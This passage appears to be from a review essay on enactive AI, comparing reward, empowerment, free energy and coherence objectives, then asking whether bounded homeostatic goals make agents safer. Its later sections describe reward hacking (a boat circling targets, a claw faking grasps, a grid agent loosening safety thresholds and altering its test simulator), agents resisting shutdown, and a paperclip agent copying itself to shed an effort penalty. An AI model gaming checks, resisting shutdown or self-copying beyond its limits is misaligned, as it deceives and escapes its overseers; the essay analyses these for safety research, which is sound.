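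In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the agent's internal state, but the modeller still chooses the set point and the formula for the drive. *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control* (2020) acknowledges a similar difficulty for active inference, in which the designer specifies preferred outcomes instead of rewards. Much of the work of designing rewards may move to choosing those outcomes.

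Rafiee and Sutton also consider *intrinsic motivation*, in which an agent rewards itself for things like getting better at predicting its surroundings. They see this as a step towards the agent having its own criteria. But someone still had to decide that better prediction should count as success.

A defender of reinforcement learning can reply that organisms did not choose their norms either. According to *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), theories that derive reward from homeostasis ultimately appeal to evolution to explain set points and drives. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) summarises a framework by Satinder Singh and colleagues in which a search process selects reward functions for the evolutionary success they bring. Singh and colleagues concluded that intrinsic and extrinsic reward differ only in degree. The defender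 can therefore argue that if an outside origin prevents a norm from belonging to an agent, hunger does not belong to an animal.

This reply is convincing about reward signals but less so about needs, and Keramati and Gutkin's work shows how the two can differ. They propose that animals use a food's taste and other sensations in the mouth to estimate how much it will satisfy a need. This would explain why food delivered straight into the bloodstream reduces the deficit but is not rewarding. When they gave especially tasty food a bonus in their simulations, the agent ate more and settled above its set point. If the drive is the square of the deviation from the set point, a bonus of T for each portion of size K has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). For portions of 2 units, a bonus of 8 would raise it by 2 units.

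Evolution may have given animals a taste for sugar much as an engineer gives a robot a reward. But the bonus for tasty food did not change how much energy the simulated body needed. An enactivist can say that a lack of energy is bad for an animal because its body will break down without energy, whatever the history of its species. The chemist's hand-assembled bacterium from the earlier example would have the same need, even though it has no evolutionary history.

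The outside origin of reward cannot be the whole objection to it, because evolution also shaped the metabolism that creates an animal's needs. Enactivists therefore have to distinguish how a norm arose from what sustains it now. Their complaint about an ordinary reinforcement learner should be that nothing it needs depends on its reward. Training may change the policy of a program that loses every game, but losing does not make the program fall apart. The objection then rests on the earlier claim that only a system whose existence depends on its own activity can have something at stake.

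Evolution also creates a difficulty for enactivists. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that survival may be a means to reproduction, and that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a reward as aligned with evolution if maximising it also maximises fitness, which depends on both survival and reproduction. A parent that dies defending its young may increase its fitness, but it fails to maintain itself. If the parent is still acting on a norm of its own, not all of an organism's norms can come from its need to maintain itself.

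### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) goes further than the reward hypothesis by proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception and learning, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. On this view, an agent that gets good enough at maximising a simple reward in a rich environment will develop these abilities because it needs them. Sutton co-wrote both this paper and *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*. The two are compatible because maximising a reward could produce every ability we associate with intelligence even if the reward came entirely from an engineer.

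If Silver and colleagues are right, a designer can build a capable machine without giving it constitutive autonomy. Today's most capable agents are only partial evidence for their hypothesis, because developers train them on huge amounts of text as well as on rewards.

One of Silver and colleagues' examples is a squirrel that acts to maximise its food consumption. Taken literally, this describes a regulating animal poorly, because at some point the animal does better to stop eating. One can repair the example by defining reward as a reduction in drive, as Keramati and Gutkin do. The squirrel then maximises its reward by regulating its energy, and it should behave the same way under both accounts.

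But each repair of this kind makes the hypothesis harder to test. If theorists may revise the reward whenever an animal does something unexpected, no behaviour can count against the claim that it maximises reward, and the same claim could be made about a river. *Reward is not enough* (2022) objects that reward maximisation neither explains what we observe nor helps as a framework for studying intelligence. This objection is too sweeping, because a theory that specifies the reward in advance can make testable predictions.

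*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes only the assumption that the reward must be a single number. Silver and colleagues hold that one number can represent a weighted combination of several objectives. For an animal that needs both food and water, however, any fixed weighting implies that enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. The designer can add heavy penalties at the limits for food and water, which works if the animal can stay safely within both. If it cannot, the weights determine which risk it should take, whereas a rule that only requires it to stay within its limits does not.

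## Measures of coupling used as objectives: empowerment, free energy and coherence

Somebody has to decide which events count as good, whether a designer uses one reward or several. Some researchers have tried to avoid this decision by looking for a quantity that measures the relation between an agent and its environment instead of success at a task. Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence what it will sense. Free energy measures how badly an agent's model of the world fits what it senses. Coherence, the newest of these ideas, concerns how well agent and environment are attuned to each other. An agent could pursue any of these quantities without a task reward, but it might still be maximising a single number.

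### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They treated the route from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings as a communication channel, like a telephone line, and defined empowerment as the most information this channel could carry. In a state s, it is

E(s) = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

A is the agent's action and S′ is what it senses afterwards. H(S′) is the uncertainty about the next sensor reading, in bits, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. The difference, I, is the information the reading carries about the action. "Max" means the highest value over all the ways the agent could randomise its actions. If each action always leads to the same reading, H(S′ | A) is zero, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can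 produce.

Suppose an agent on a grid senses its position and can move north, south, east or west. In an open cell, the four moves lead to four different cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave it where it is, so there are three distinct outcomes and its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. To reach this figure, the agent would have to make each open move a third of the time and split the remaining third between the two blocked moves. Choosing all four moves equally often would give only 1.5 bits, because the agent would stay put half the time. If the floor were so slippery that every move sent it to a random neighbouring cell, its empowerment would be zero.

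These probabilities are used only to calculate empowerment, and the agent does not have to act randomly. An agent that maximises empowerment calculates the empowerment of the states it could reach and heads for the state with the highest value. It would leave the corner, but would then have no preference among the other cells. Even a cell beside a wall has an empowerment of 2 bits, because the blocked move leaves the agent where it is, which counts as a fourth outcome.

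The main attraction of empowerment over plain reward is that nobody has to specify a task. The agent needs only a model of how its actions affect its sensors, and the same formula applies to any body. Klyubin and colleagues used empowerment as the score for evolving an agent's sensors and actuators.

### Does maximising empowerment meet the enactive requirements?

In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge argue that empowerment maximisation can satisfy both of Froese and Ziemke's design principles. Their case for autonomy starts from an organism's need for energy and materials. An organism with no influence over what it senses cannot obtain these or recover without help, so they conclude that zero empowerment marks the boundary of viability. An agent that keeps its empowerment above zero also preserves its capacity to do so, and they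 regard this self-referential loop as a form of organisational closure.

Guckelsberger and Salge illustrate the advantage of empowerment over ordinary homeostasis with a robot that somebody switches off. Its battery may still be full, so a controller that monitored only energy would detect no problem. Its empowerment, however, drops to zero, because nothing it could do would restore its control. They point out that a robot that maintained its empowerment would therefore try to stop people from switching it off.

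Their example of adaptivity is an agent crossing a narrow bridge in a high wind. The agent is unharmed anywhere on the bridge, but near the edge it is more likely to be blown off and lose all control. Its expected future empowerment is lower there, so it has a reason to keep to the middle. In their view, this satisfies Di Paolo's requirement that a system distinguish tendencies towards the boundary from tendencies away from it. In an earlier simulation by Guckelsberger and Polani, agents that maximised empowerment also stayed alive when energy was scarce.

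Guckelsberger and Salge concede that maximising empowerment cannot make an agent precarious, and that their argument assumes a boundary between the agent and its environment. These concessions undermine the claim about autonomy. The agent on the grid keeps its empowerment above zero for as long as the program runs, but it produces none of its own parts and would not decay if it stopped moving. Maximising empowerment can at most help maintain a system that already produces itself.

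The case for adaptivity is better, though it depends on how far ahead the agent looks. A robot with enough charge for one last move has the same 2 bits of one-step empowerment as a fully charged robot. To detect the danger, it must consider sequences of actions that extend past the point where the battery runs out. If the only charger were in the corner, an agent that looked one step ahead would move away from it to gain 0.42 bits. A designer therefore has to choose a horizon long enough that keeping options open also requires the agent to meet its needs.

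Empowerment is also a single number that the agent maximises. Guckelsberger and Salge count it as an advantage that such an agent continually improves its control, whereas Di Paolo's definition requires action only near the boundary of viability. Since each state has an empowerment value, an engineer could give that value to an ordinary reinforcement learner as its reward. The proposal therefore changes the source of the reward but keeps maximisation. A designer could instead require the agent only to keep its empowerment above some minimum. This would be a viability constraint, but the designer would have to choose the minimum.

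### Surprise and free energy

The free energy principle, developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, starts from the fact that living things stay within a small part of their possible states. Fish stay in water, and human body temperature stays near 37°C. Being on land is a very improbable state for a fish. The *surprise* of an observation o is a measure of its improbability, −log₂ p(o), rather than a feeling. An observation with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits.

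Kiverstein and colleagues explain that a system generally cannot calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. *Free energy* is a substitute that depends only on its observations, its model and its current beliefs:

F = −log₂ p(o) + D

D measures how far the system's beliefs about the hidden causes are from the best beliefs it could hold, given its model and the observation. D is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise.

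Suppose a lizard's model gives feeling cold a probability of 25% and feeling warm 75%, and implies that when the lizard feels cold, there is an 80% chance it is in the shade. The lizard feels cold, which has a surprise of 2 bits. If it still thinks sun and shade are equally likely, D is 0.32 bits and its free energy is 2.32 bits. Changing its belief to 80% shade reduces D to zero and its free energy to 2 bits. Further changes to its beliefs about the cause can't reduce free energy below this, because it still feels cold. But if it moves into the sun and feels warm, its surprise falls to 0.42 bits.

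*Active inference* is an approach to modelling agents that treats both perception and action as ways of reducing free energy. It depends on using probability in an unusual way, to represent preferences as expectations. The lizard's model must make warmth probable because lizards need warmth, even if this particular lizard has always lived in the cold.

### Expected free energy and the simulated bacterium

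An agent that plans cannot yet know what it will observe, so it compares its options by their *expected free energy*. In the version that Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, use, this is approximately

G = −(expected information gain) − (expected value of log₂ P(o))

The information gain, or *epistemic value*, is how much the agent expects to learn about the world. The expected logarithm, or *instrumental value*, is higher when the agent expects observations that are probable under its model, which are the ones the agent prefers. Both terms are subtracted in G, so the option with the lowest G has the highest sum of epistemic and instrumental value.

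Tschantz and colleagues tested this on a simulated bacterium that could run forwards or tumble into a random new direction. At each step it sensed only whether it was facing up or down a chemical gradient. It preferred to face up, but had to learn what running and tumbling did.

A simplified version of its choice shows how the two values interact. Suppose its preference assigns a probability of 90% to facing up, so that facing up has a surprise of 0.15 bits and facing down has a surprise of 3.32 bits. It knows that tumbling leaves it facing up 60% of the time. It does not know whether running does so 10% or 90% of the time, and considers the two equally likely.

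| Action | Expected surprise | Expected information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumble | 1.42 | 0 | 1.42 |
| Run | 1.74 | 0.53 | 1.21 |

An agent that considered only its goal would tumble, because it expects tumbling to work more often than running. The active inference agent runs, because the value of learning whether running works outweighs the difference in expected success.

The experiment compared four ways of choosing actions while learning: minimising expected free energy, pursuing only the goal, pursuing only information, and acting at random. After learning, all the agents chose actions by minimising expected free energy, so any differences came from what they had learned. Those that had also minimised it while learning needed the fewest steps to become good at finding the source of the chemical. After 4,000 learning steps, 36% of the goal-only learners could not climb the chemical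 gradient at all, while every agent in the other groups could climb it to some extent.

In one of the failures, which Tschantz and colleagues examined, the agent had come to believe wrongly that tumbling was the better way to keep facing up the gradient, so it tumbled constantly and never collected the evidence that would have corrected this belief. An agent that minimised expected free energy had a similar mistaken belief. It tumbled for about 900 steps, until it had so little left to learn from tumbling that running became more attractive, and then discovered that running worked.

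The agents that minimised expected free energy ended up with less accurate models of their world than the random and information-seeking agents. They had learned a great deal about running up the gradient, which mattered for their goal, and less about everything else. This fits the enactive view that an agent does not need a complete picture of its surroundings.

The result is weaker as evidence against reward. The goal-only agents did not explore, whereas reinforcement learners normally do, if only by sometimes acting at random. Even the learners that acted at random avoided the trap here, although Tschantz and colleagues found that random exploration produced much less accurate models in a larger environment. Expected free energy adds to plain reward a principled way to decide when exploration is worthwhile. Reinforcement learning researchers also give agents bonuses for reducing uncertainty.

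Active inference ultimately optimises one number. Tschantz and colleagues describe the pursuit of goals and of information as parts of "a single imperative". If a designer defines the reward for an observation as log₂ P(o), instrumental value equals expected reward. Information gain, however, depends on what the agent already believes, so a reward can express it only if the state includes those beliefs as well as the outside world. Adding the battery's charge to the state solved the problem of the robot with two rooms in the same way.

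### Can active inference describe an autonomous agent?

For enactivists, the more important question is whether free energy can describe a system with norms of its own. Kiverstein and colleagues think it can. One of them, Tom Froese, also co-wrote the paper that proposed the enactive design principles.

The free energy principle is so general that it applies even to two pendulums hanging from the same beam. They come to swing in step, and since each one's motion then carries information about the other's, a modeller can describe them as inferring each other's movements. Kiverstein and colleagues call this *mere active inference*, and reserve *adaptive active inference* for systems that select sequences of actions by expected free energy and can thereby change their relation to the environment. Their main example is the simulated bacterium. They suggest that a fall in its free energy signals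 to it that things are going well, and a rise that they are going badly.

Kiverstein and colleagues model autonomy with the *Markov blanket*, a set of sensory and active states that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Given the state of the blanket, the inside and outside provide no further information about each other. They propose that every process in a self-sustaining network has such a blanket. Process A enables process B if A's activity keeps B's sensory states within the range B needs to continue. If such links form a closed loop, the network maintains itself. They apply this model to the habits of sensorimotor autonomy.

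This is a sketch, with the formal models left to future research. The simulated bacterium does not supply what is missing, because it has no metabolism and nothing happens to it if it never finds food. Its modellers also specified its preference for facing up the gradient. It counts as regulating its interaction with the environment only on the weak reading of the adaptivity principle. Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge the objection that such an agent may model autonomy without being autonomous.

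The simulation also does not show how real bacteria work, as Tschantz and colleagues make clear. According to *Born to act*, signals from a bacterium's receptors pass directly to its molecular motor, so it responds automatically and cannot delay acting. A real bacterium, the enactivists' standard example of a minimal agent, may therefore lack the planning that Kiverstein and colleagues use to distinguish adaptive systems from pendulums.

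### The objection from history

Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, in *Laying down a forking path* (2022), argue that the free energy principle, as it stands, is incompatible with enactivism. The principle's derivation assumes that a system reaches a *non-equilibrium steady state*. In such a state, energy flows through the system and its condition keeps changing, but the long-run probability of finding it in any given condition stays the same.

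According to Di Paolo and colleagues, adaptivity breaks this assumption by definition. A system drifting towards breakdown saves itself by altering the conditions that produce the drift. It may change how it interacts with the environment, connect to something new or drop an old constraint. Development can change which variables we need to describe the system. A description of how a baby crawls, for example, does not include the coordination it will need to walk. The probabilities that held before such a change no longer hold after it, whereas in a steady state the system's past eventually stops affecting its behaviour.

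They also object to treating persistence as self-production. A crystal organises itself as it forms and then persists, but it does not keep regenerating the processes that made it. Similarly, the derivation assumes a Markov blanket already exists, while a cell has to build its membrane.

Kiverstein and colleagues agree that adaptivity involves such transitions but deny that this rules out free energy. Agents that balance goals against exploration must sometimes let their free energy rise. They argue that this requires *metastable* dynamics, in which a system moves between patterns of activity without settling permanently into any. In their view, such a system can be sensitive to its history and still return, on average, to the same set of states.

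Di Paolo and colleagues had anticipated such a reply. If all the changes in a person's life were switches between patterns within one lifelong steady state, everything the person did would be statistically routine, even learning to drive for the first time. Metastability explains how a system can move among the patterns available to it, but not how new patterns become available.

The objection is most convincing about growth and development. A steady state requires a system to keep returning to its states in fixed proportions, but an organism goes through childhood only once, so a steady state can only approximate part of its life. For smaller changes, a modeller can often answer the objection by treating the altered condition as another variable and keeping the laws of the enlarged system fixed. Di Paolo and colleagues do not claim to have proved that no future version of the free energy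 principle could accommodate history, and they accept that free energy models can be useful for analysing data.

### The objection from symmetry

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested the principle's assumptions on some of the simplest systems to which it might apply:

dz/dt = J(z − ρ) + noise

Here z lists the states of the environment, the sensors, the actuators and the agent's interior, ρ gives their average values, and J contains the strength of each state's influence on the others. The team studied systems where these influences are weak.

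The derivation requires a Markov blanket and no *solenoidal* flow between the four groups of states. Solenoidal flow is the part of a system's motion that circulates instead of heading towards more probable states. Aguilera and colleagues found that having sensors and actuators between the agent and the environment does not guarantee either condition. To remove the solenoidal links, they had to make every influence between groups equal in both directions. They also had to cut some connections, leaving direct links only between the environment and the sensors, the sensors and the actuators, and the actuators and the inside of the agent.

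Few agents are like this. Light from a lamp affects an eye, but the eye has no equal effect on the lamp, and a hand can push a cup without going through the eye first. Interactional asymmetry requires the agent to modulate the coupling, not to have more influence than the environment, so the finding does not exclude it, although it appears to. The strengths in J never change, so none of the systems tested could modulate its coupling, whether or not its influences were symmetrical.

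Aguilera and colleagues raise a separate problem, even for systems that meet the conditions. The principle describes a system's average rate of change for a given state of its blanket, which leaves out how the system reached its present state. In one of their examples, the system spirals in towards a resting point while the average flow points away from it. They compare this to saying that organisms maximise fitness on average, which reveals little about what a particular organism will do next.

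In reply, Kiverstein and colleagues say that the critics mistake an idealisation for a literal description. They argue that a living system can temporarily violate the blanket condition and still conform to it over the long run, and that these violations may allow it to modulate its coupling. They also note that the simulated bacterium switches between running and tumbling by itself.

This is a reasonable way to defend an idealisation, but if the assumptions fail when an agent is regulating its coupling, the principle is least informative about the behaviour that enactivists most want to explain. The bacterium is not evidence for the principle either, because its programmers designed it to minimise free energy. Two of them, Tschantz and Buckley, also co-wrote the critique. An engineer can build agents by active inference even if the principle turns out to be false of most living things.

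### Coherence and worlds that are not Markov

In reinforcement learning, a state is *Markov* if it contains everything about the past that helps to predict the future. The tilt of a stick balanced on the palm is not a Markov state, because a stick at a given angle may be falling or recovering. Adding the velocity of the tilt makes the state Markov in the simple model used earlier. If an agent's observations are not Markov, it has to construct a better state from them, usually with memory.

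In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) argue that reward maximisation alone is insufficient for learning intelligent behaviour. They present the paper as a refinement of the hypothesis in *Reward is enough*, which Precup also co-authored. Their argument concerns actions that organise the agent's situation, such as tidying a desk before starting work. Expert Tetris players, for example, rotate falling pieces on the screen when they could rotate them in their heads. Another example is Otto, a character invented by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes addresses in a notebook that serves as his memory.

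Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that actions such as writing a note may eventually lead to more reward, but deny that reward drives them. Such an action brings no reward itself, and the standard learning equations treat the missing information as noise, which hides the benefit. To see how a note can lead to more reward, suppose that reaching a museum gives a reward of 10 and writing down the address reduces the return by 1. An agent that writes the note always arrives and gets a return of 9, while an agent that doesn't arrives half the time and gets an average return of 5.

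Suppose the agent's state on the way to the museum does not record whether it has a note. If it has written one on half of its trips, it will estimate the value of being on the way at 7.5, with or without a note. A method that scores an action by the estimated value of the next state will then give writing 7.5 − 1 = 6.5 and not writing 7.5. The agent will learn not to write, although writing is much better.

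This difficulty is real, but it comes from the learning method. The reward ranks the two courses of action correctly, and a method that waited for the outcome of each whole trip would find returns of 9 and 5. Including the note in the state would also solve the problem. Harutyunyan and colleagues reply to this sort of point by observing that practitioners routinely add extra objectives to help agents form good representations, which suggests that reward alone is a poor training signal. This supports changing the training objective, but it does not show that the finished agent's note-taking serves anything other than reward.

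### Coherence as the alignment of complex numbers

Harutyunyan and colleagues informally define *coherence* as a drive towards a "resonant coupling" between agent and environment, and relate it to enactive sense-making. Agent and environment work as a unit when, for example, the desk is tidy or the address in the notebook is legible. In their view, a Markov state is a special case in which this happens trivially, because the workspace is already in order.

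They do not want to add coherence as another reward, since that would only create another trade-off. They propose instead to change the kind of number from which agents calculate value. Many reinforcement learners estimate the value of an action by multiplying *features*, which describe how the environment appears, by *weights*, which the agent has learned, and adding up the results. In the proposal, features and weights become complex numbers. Each then has an angle, or *phase*, as well as a size. For one feature φ and one weight w, the product is

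w*φ = |w||φ| (cos Δ + i sin Δ)

where Δ is the angle between them and the asterisk means that the angle of w is reversed before multiplying. The real part is the value that the agent seeks to increase. The imaginary part represents tension or confusion between agent and environment. Coherence is formally the alignment of the phases, so that Δ = 0. For a feature of size 2 and a weight of size 3, the results are:

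| Angle Δ | Real part | Imaginary part |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 6 | 0 |
| 60° | 3 | 5.2 |
| 90° | 0 | 6 |
| 180° | −6 | 0 |

Reducing the angle from 60° to 0° doubles the real value without changing either size. Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest that an agent could gain value this way by organising its surroundings, even before it receives any reward. They contrast this with minimising surprise, which could lead an agent to sit in a dark room where nothing unexpected happens. A coherence-seeking agent would benefit from encountering confusion and resolving it. Active inference agents that also value information have a similar reason to leave the room, so the contrast applies only to the simplest form of free energy minimisation.

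Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest that an interaction is effectively Markov when the imaginary part vanishes, but the last row of the table shows that it also vanishes when agent and environment are exactly opposed. With many features, positive and negative imaginary parts can also cancel out. The paper mentions standard measures of overall alignment that could help with this cancellation.

The real part also contains nothing new by itself. If w = a + bi and φ = c + di, it equals ac + bd, which an ordinary learner would calculate from two real features and two real weights. Any advantage must therefore come from how the agent uses the imaginary part in learning, and the paper gives no rule for this.

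A more serious problem is that an agent might raise value by turning its weights to match its features, without getting any better at the task. Value normally estimates future reward, and experience corrects the estimate if it is too high, but alignment could raise value without any reward. Harutyunyan and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal disturbs the usual equations for learning value, and leave fixing this to later work.

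The agent would still maximise one number, the real part of its value, because complex numbers have no natural order from smaller to larger and so the whole value cannot be maximised. Reward still comes from outside, and nothing in the proposal makes the agent precarious or gives it needs. The paper reports no experiments and no algorithm. It does cite networks trained on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces, which developed phase-like representations without anyone designing them. But that task is periodic, and Harutyunyan and colleagues note that their analogies suit periodic phenomena best. Someone would need to supply a learning rule before testing whether a coherent agent learns to keep a notebook sooner than an ordinary reward maximiser with a good memory.

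## Are agents with bounded goals safer than maximisers?

Agents built around empowerment, expected free energy or coherence would still maximise or minimise a single number. Many AI safety researchers think this is dangerous whatever the number measures. A *bounded* goal is one that an agent can fully satisfy, such as keeping a room at 20°C or a battery at least half charged. An agent with bounded goals might be safer than a maximiser even if it has no needs of its own and a designer picked all its targets.

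### What people fear about maximisers

Designers can rarely express everything they want as a number, so they reward a *proxy*, something measurable that usually accompanies what they want. An agent that pursues the proxy hard enough may find ways to raise it without producing the intended result. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) recounts the case of an agent rewarded with its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared, instead of finishing the race. It scored about 20% more than human players on average. In the combat game StarCraft II, agents rewarded for damaging enemy units learned to let the units' shields regenerate so that they could damage them again.

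Neither agent ever had enough reward, so both had a reason to continue. But goals with a natural end point can go wrong too. In another of these cases, people trained a robotic claw to grasp objects by watching pairs of video clips and choosing the better attempt. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Similarly, a cap on the CoastRunners score would have limited how long the boat circled, but would not have made it finish the race.

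These failures did little harm. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when a proxy would lead to disaster. They imagine a highly capable coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages and alters the simulator to keep passing the tests, which creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. A less competent agent would be harmless because it would struggle to get its code changes accepted.

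The grid also shows why a maximiser might take extreme measures for small gains. If the reward depends only on outages and test results, preventing one more outage a year is worth any risk that the reward leaves out.

Marklund and colleagues prove a general result about agents that know their environment well and choose whatever policy has the highest expected proxy reward. The reward must be fixed in advance and depend only on outcomes. To keep such an agent above a safety threshold, the proxy must contain at least

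d / p

bits of information about what the designer really wants. Here p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, taken for the outcome where this probability is highest, and d grows as safe outcomes become rarer. If d were 1,000 bits and p were one in a million, the proxy would need a billion bits. Marklund and colleagues expect the figure for the grid agent to be vastly greater, since describing a single outcome might take terabytes.

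The result depends on the strong assumption that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. People's preferences are more regular than this. For example, someone who objects to a blackout in one city will probably object to one in the next. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the requirement would remain very large, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. The theorem also does not cover agents whose designers keep correcting the objective, or trained models that do not explicitly maximise anything when deployed.

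A bounded goal does not escape the theorem. A reward for keeping outages at exactly two a year also depends only on outcomes, and the agent could reach that target by tampering with the thresholds. What helps in the model is weaker optimisation. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that chooses its policy to maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from a default policy)

With a small λ, the agent stays close to harmless default behaviour, and with a large λ it approaches a pure maximiser. Under a mild condition, some proxy and some value of λ provably do better than the default, however little information the designer can supply.

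The proof does not show how to find that value in practice. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimising a proxy starts to make things worse. The title refers to *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They add that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because the model, data and computing power are all limited. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation. Their case for caution is reasonable, but their suggestion that severe failure is the default is less well supported. It relies heavily on the fact that nobody has described the gap between proxy and intention well enough to rule such failure out, and a failure that cannot be ruled out may still be unlikely.

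### Several set points at once

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia, argued in January 2025 that designers should give agents several homeostatic goals at once. For each goal, both too little and too much are bad. His simple version of the reward is

reward = −Σ wᵢ (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

The sum runs over all the goals, and wᵢ is the weight of goal i. The highest possible reward is zero, which the agent gets when every variable is at its target. As in homeostatic reinforcement learning, an agent that follows this formula still maximises a reward, but Pihlakas's proposal changes the shape of that reward.

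Suppose an agent looks after a greenhouse whose plants need water and fertiliser. The target for each is 10 units, and both weights are 1. The soil now contains 4 units of water and 9 of fertiliser. The table compares Pihlakas's reward with a reward for the total amount in the soil.

| Action | Water | Fertiliser | Pihlakas's reward | Total amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 9 | −37 | 13 |
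| Add 1 unit of water | 5 | 9 | −26 | 14 |
| Add 1 unit of fertiliser | 4 | 10 | −36 | 14 |
| Add 6 units of fertiliser | 4 | 15 | −61 | 19 |

An agent that maximised the total would value a unit of water and a unit of fertiliser equally, so it would poison the plants with fertiliser if water were hard to get. Under Pihlakas's formula, a unit of water improves the reward by 11 and a unit of fertiliser by only 1, because the formula squares shortfalls, which makes large ones count for much more than small ones. To get that unit of water, the agent would even let fertiliser fall from 9 units to 7, which lowers the reward by 8, but not to 6, which lowers it by 15.

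Pihlakas expects such an agent to rest once it has met its targets, since doing more would only make things worse. This works for a task that stays finished. But soil dries out, so the greenhouse agent would have to keep acting, and might do better by building up a large reserve of water. To prevent hoarding, a designer would also need to set a target for the reserve.

He also expects bounded goals to lower the stakes, and so reduce the incentive for extreme behaviour. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta repeat this argument in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*. The greenhouse agent can gain at most 37 from its present state, however powerful it becomes, but the formula puts no limit on losses. A shortfall of 100 units incurs a penalty of 10,000, so an agent facing a severe shortage could have a strong reason to do something drastic.

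The third claim is that homeostatic agents are easier to interrupt, whereas a simple maximiser may resist being switched off because this would stop it from pursuing its goal. Whether the claim holds depends on how the agent counts the time when it is off. Suppose both variables are at their targets, the soil loses 1 unit of water per step, and someone wants to switch the agent off for ten steps. If the agent counts the deviations that build up while it is off, the interruption brings a penalty of 1² + 2² + … + 10² = 385, and the agent has a reason to resist. If its rewards stop, being off is worth zero, the best score available, and the agent has a reason to get itself switched off whenever it expects any deviation. It is indifferent only if nothing will drift while it is off. Bounded goals therefore make interruption easier for finished tasks, but designers of agents with continuing duties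 would have to address interruption separately.

None of this makes the agent autonomous in the enactive sense. The greenhouse agent would still exist if the plants died, and it satisfies only the weak reading of the adaptivity principle, because the designer wrote its set points. The safety argument does not depend on this autonomy, since it concerns how the agent acts on its norm, wherever that norm comes from. A designer who wrote the set points can also correct them.

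### The hundred paperclips

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible sacrifices everything else to that goal. A bounded version would aim for exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. A critic of Pihlakas's proposal objects that even this agent could run out of control.

Suppose the agent has made its paperclips and thinks there is a 1% chance that one is missing. Under the squared-deviation formula, its expected reward is −0.01. If counting again cut the chance to 0.01%, its expected reward would rise to −0.0001. It could raise this further by counting a third time, guarding the bin against thieves or building a fortress around it. Although the number of paperclips is limited, the agent can always become slightly more certain of it. A wider target of 95 to 105 paperclips would not remove this incentive, since the agent could still become more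 certain that the number was within it.

The designer might make the agent "lazy" by penalising effort. If the penalty for a second count is 0.05, the agent will leave the bin alone, because counting gains only 0.0099. But the agent could also copy its own program onto a rented server and delete the part that penalises effort. If the penalty for doing this is 0.005 and the copy can remove most of the remaining doubt, the agent gains by making it. The copy will then keep working to protect the bin, however much effort that takes.

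Pihlakas replies that homeostasis is only one of several properties a safe agent needs. He rejects the assumption that a helper has no downside for the main agent, because the main agent is responsible for whatever its helper does. He says the agent should also have other goals, which a fortress could harm, and should value each further gain in security less, so that it eventually turns to something else. He adds that a request for 100 paperclips seldom means the bin must contain 100 for ever, since somebody will presumably collect them.

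The last point is useful because a goal that expires gives the agent no reason to guard the bin afterwards, although it could still go on counting until the deadline. Other goals help if the designer has included the right ones. For example, a helper that occupied thousands of servers would incur a heavy penalty if there were a target for electricity use, but no penalty otherwise. As for responsibility, Pihlakas describes how the agent ought to regard its helper, but a designer would still have to find a way to write this into the agent's goals.

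Diminishing returns do not fully solve the problem either. They make each further precaution less valuable, but an agent that accepts every net improvement will still take any precaution whose benefit outweighs the effort, and the objection concerns precautions that take almost no effort. Pihlakas's design is therefore more promising for agents of roughly human ability that cannot copy themselves, because extreme precautions would usually take them a lot of effort. The objection remains serious for much more powerful agents.

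### Aiming at a value without maximising

The paperclip agent goes wrong because it still chooses the plan with the highest expected reward. The designer of an *aspiration-based agent* instead gives it a target for the average value of some quantity, and the agent chooses a plan that it expects to meet that target. Suppose plan A brings 2 units, plan B brings 10, and the target is 6. The agent can toss a coin between them, since ½ × 2 + ½ × 10 = 6. A plan that always brings 6 would do just as well. A maximiser would choose plan B, and so might a satisficer, which accepts anything good enough. An aspiration-based agent would not simply choose plan B, because an average of 10 units is above its target.

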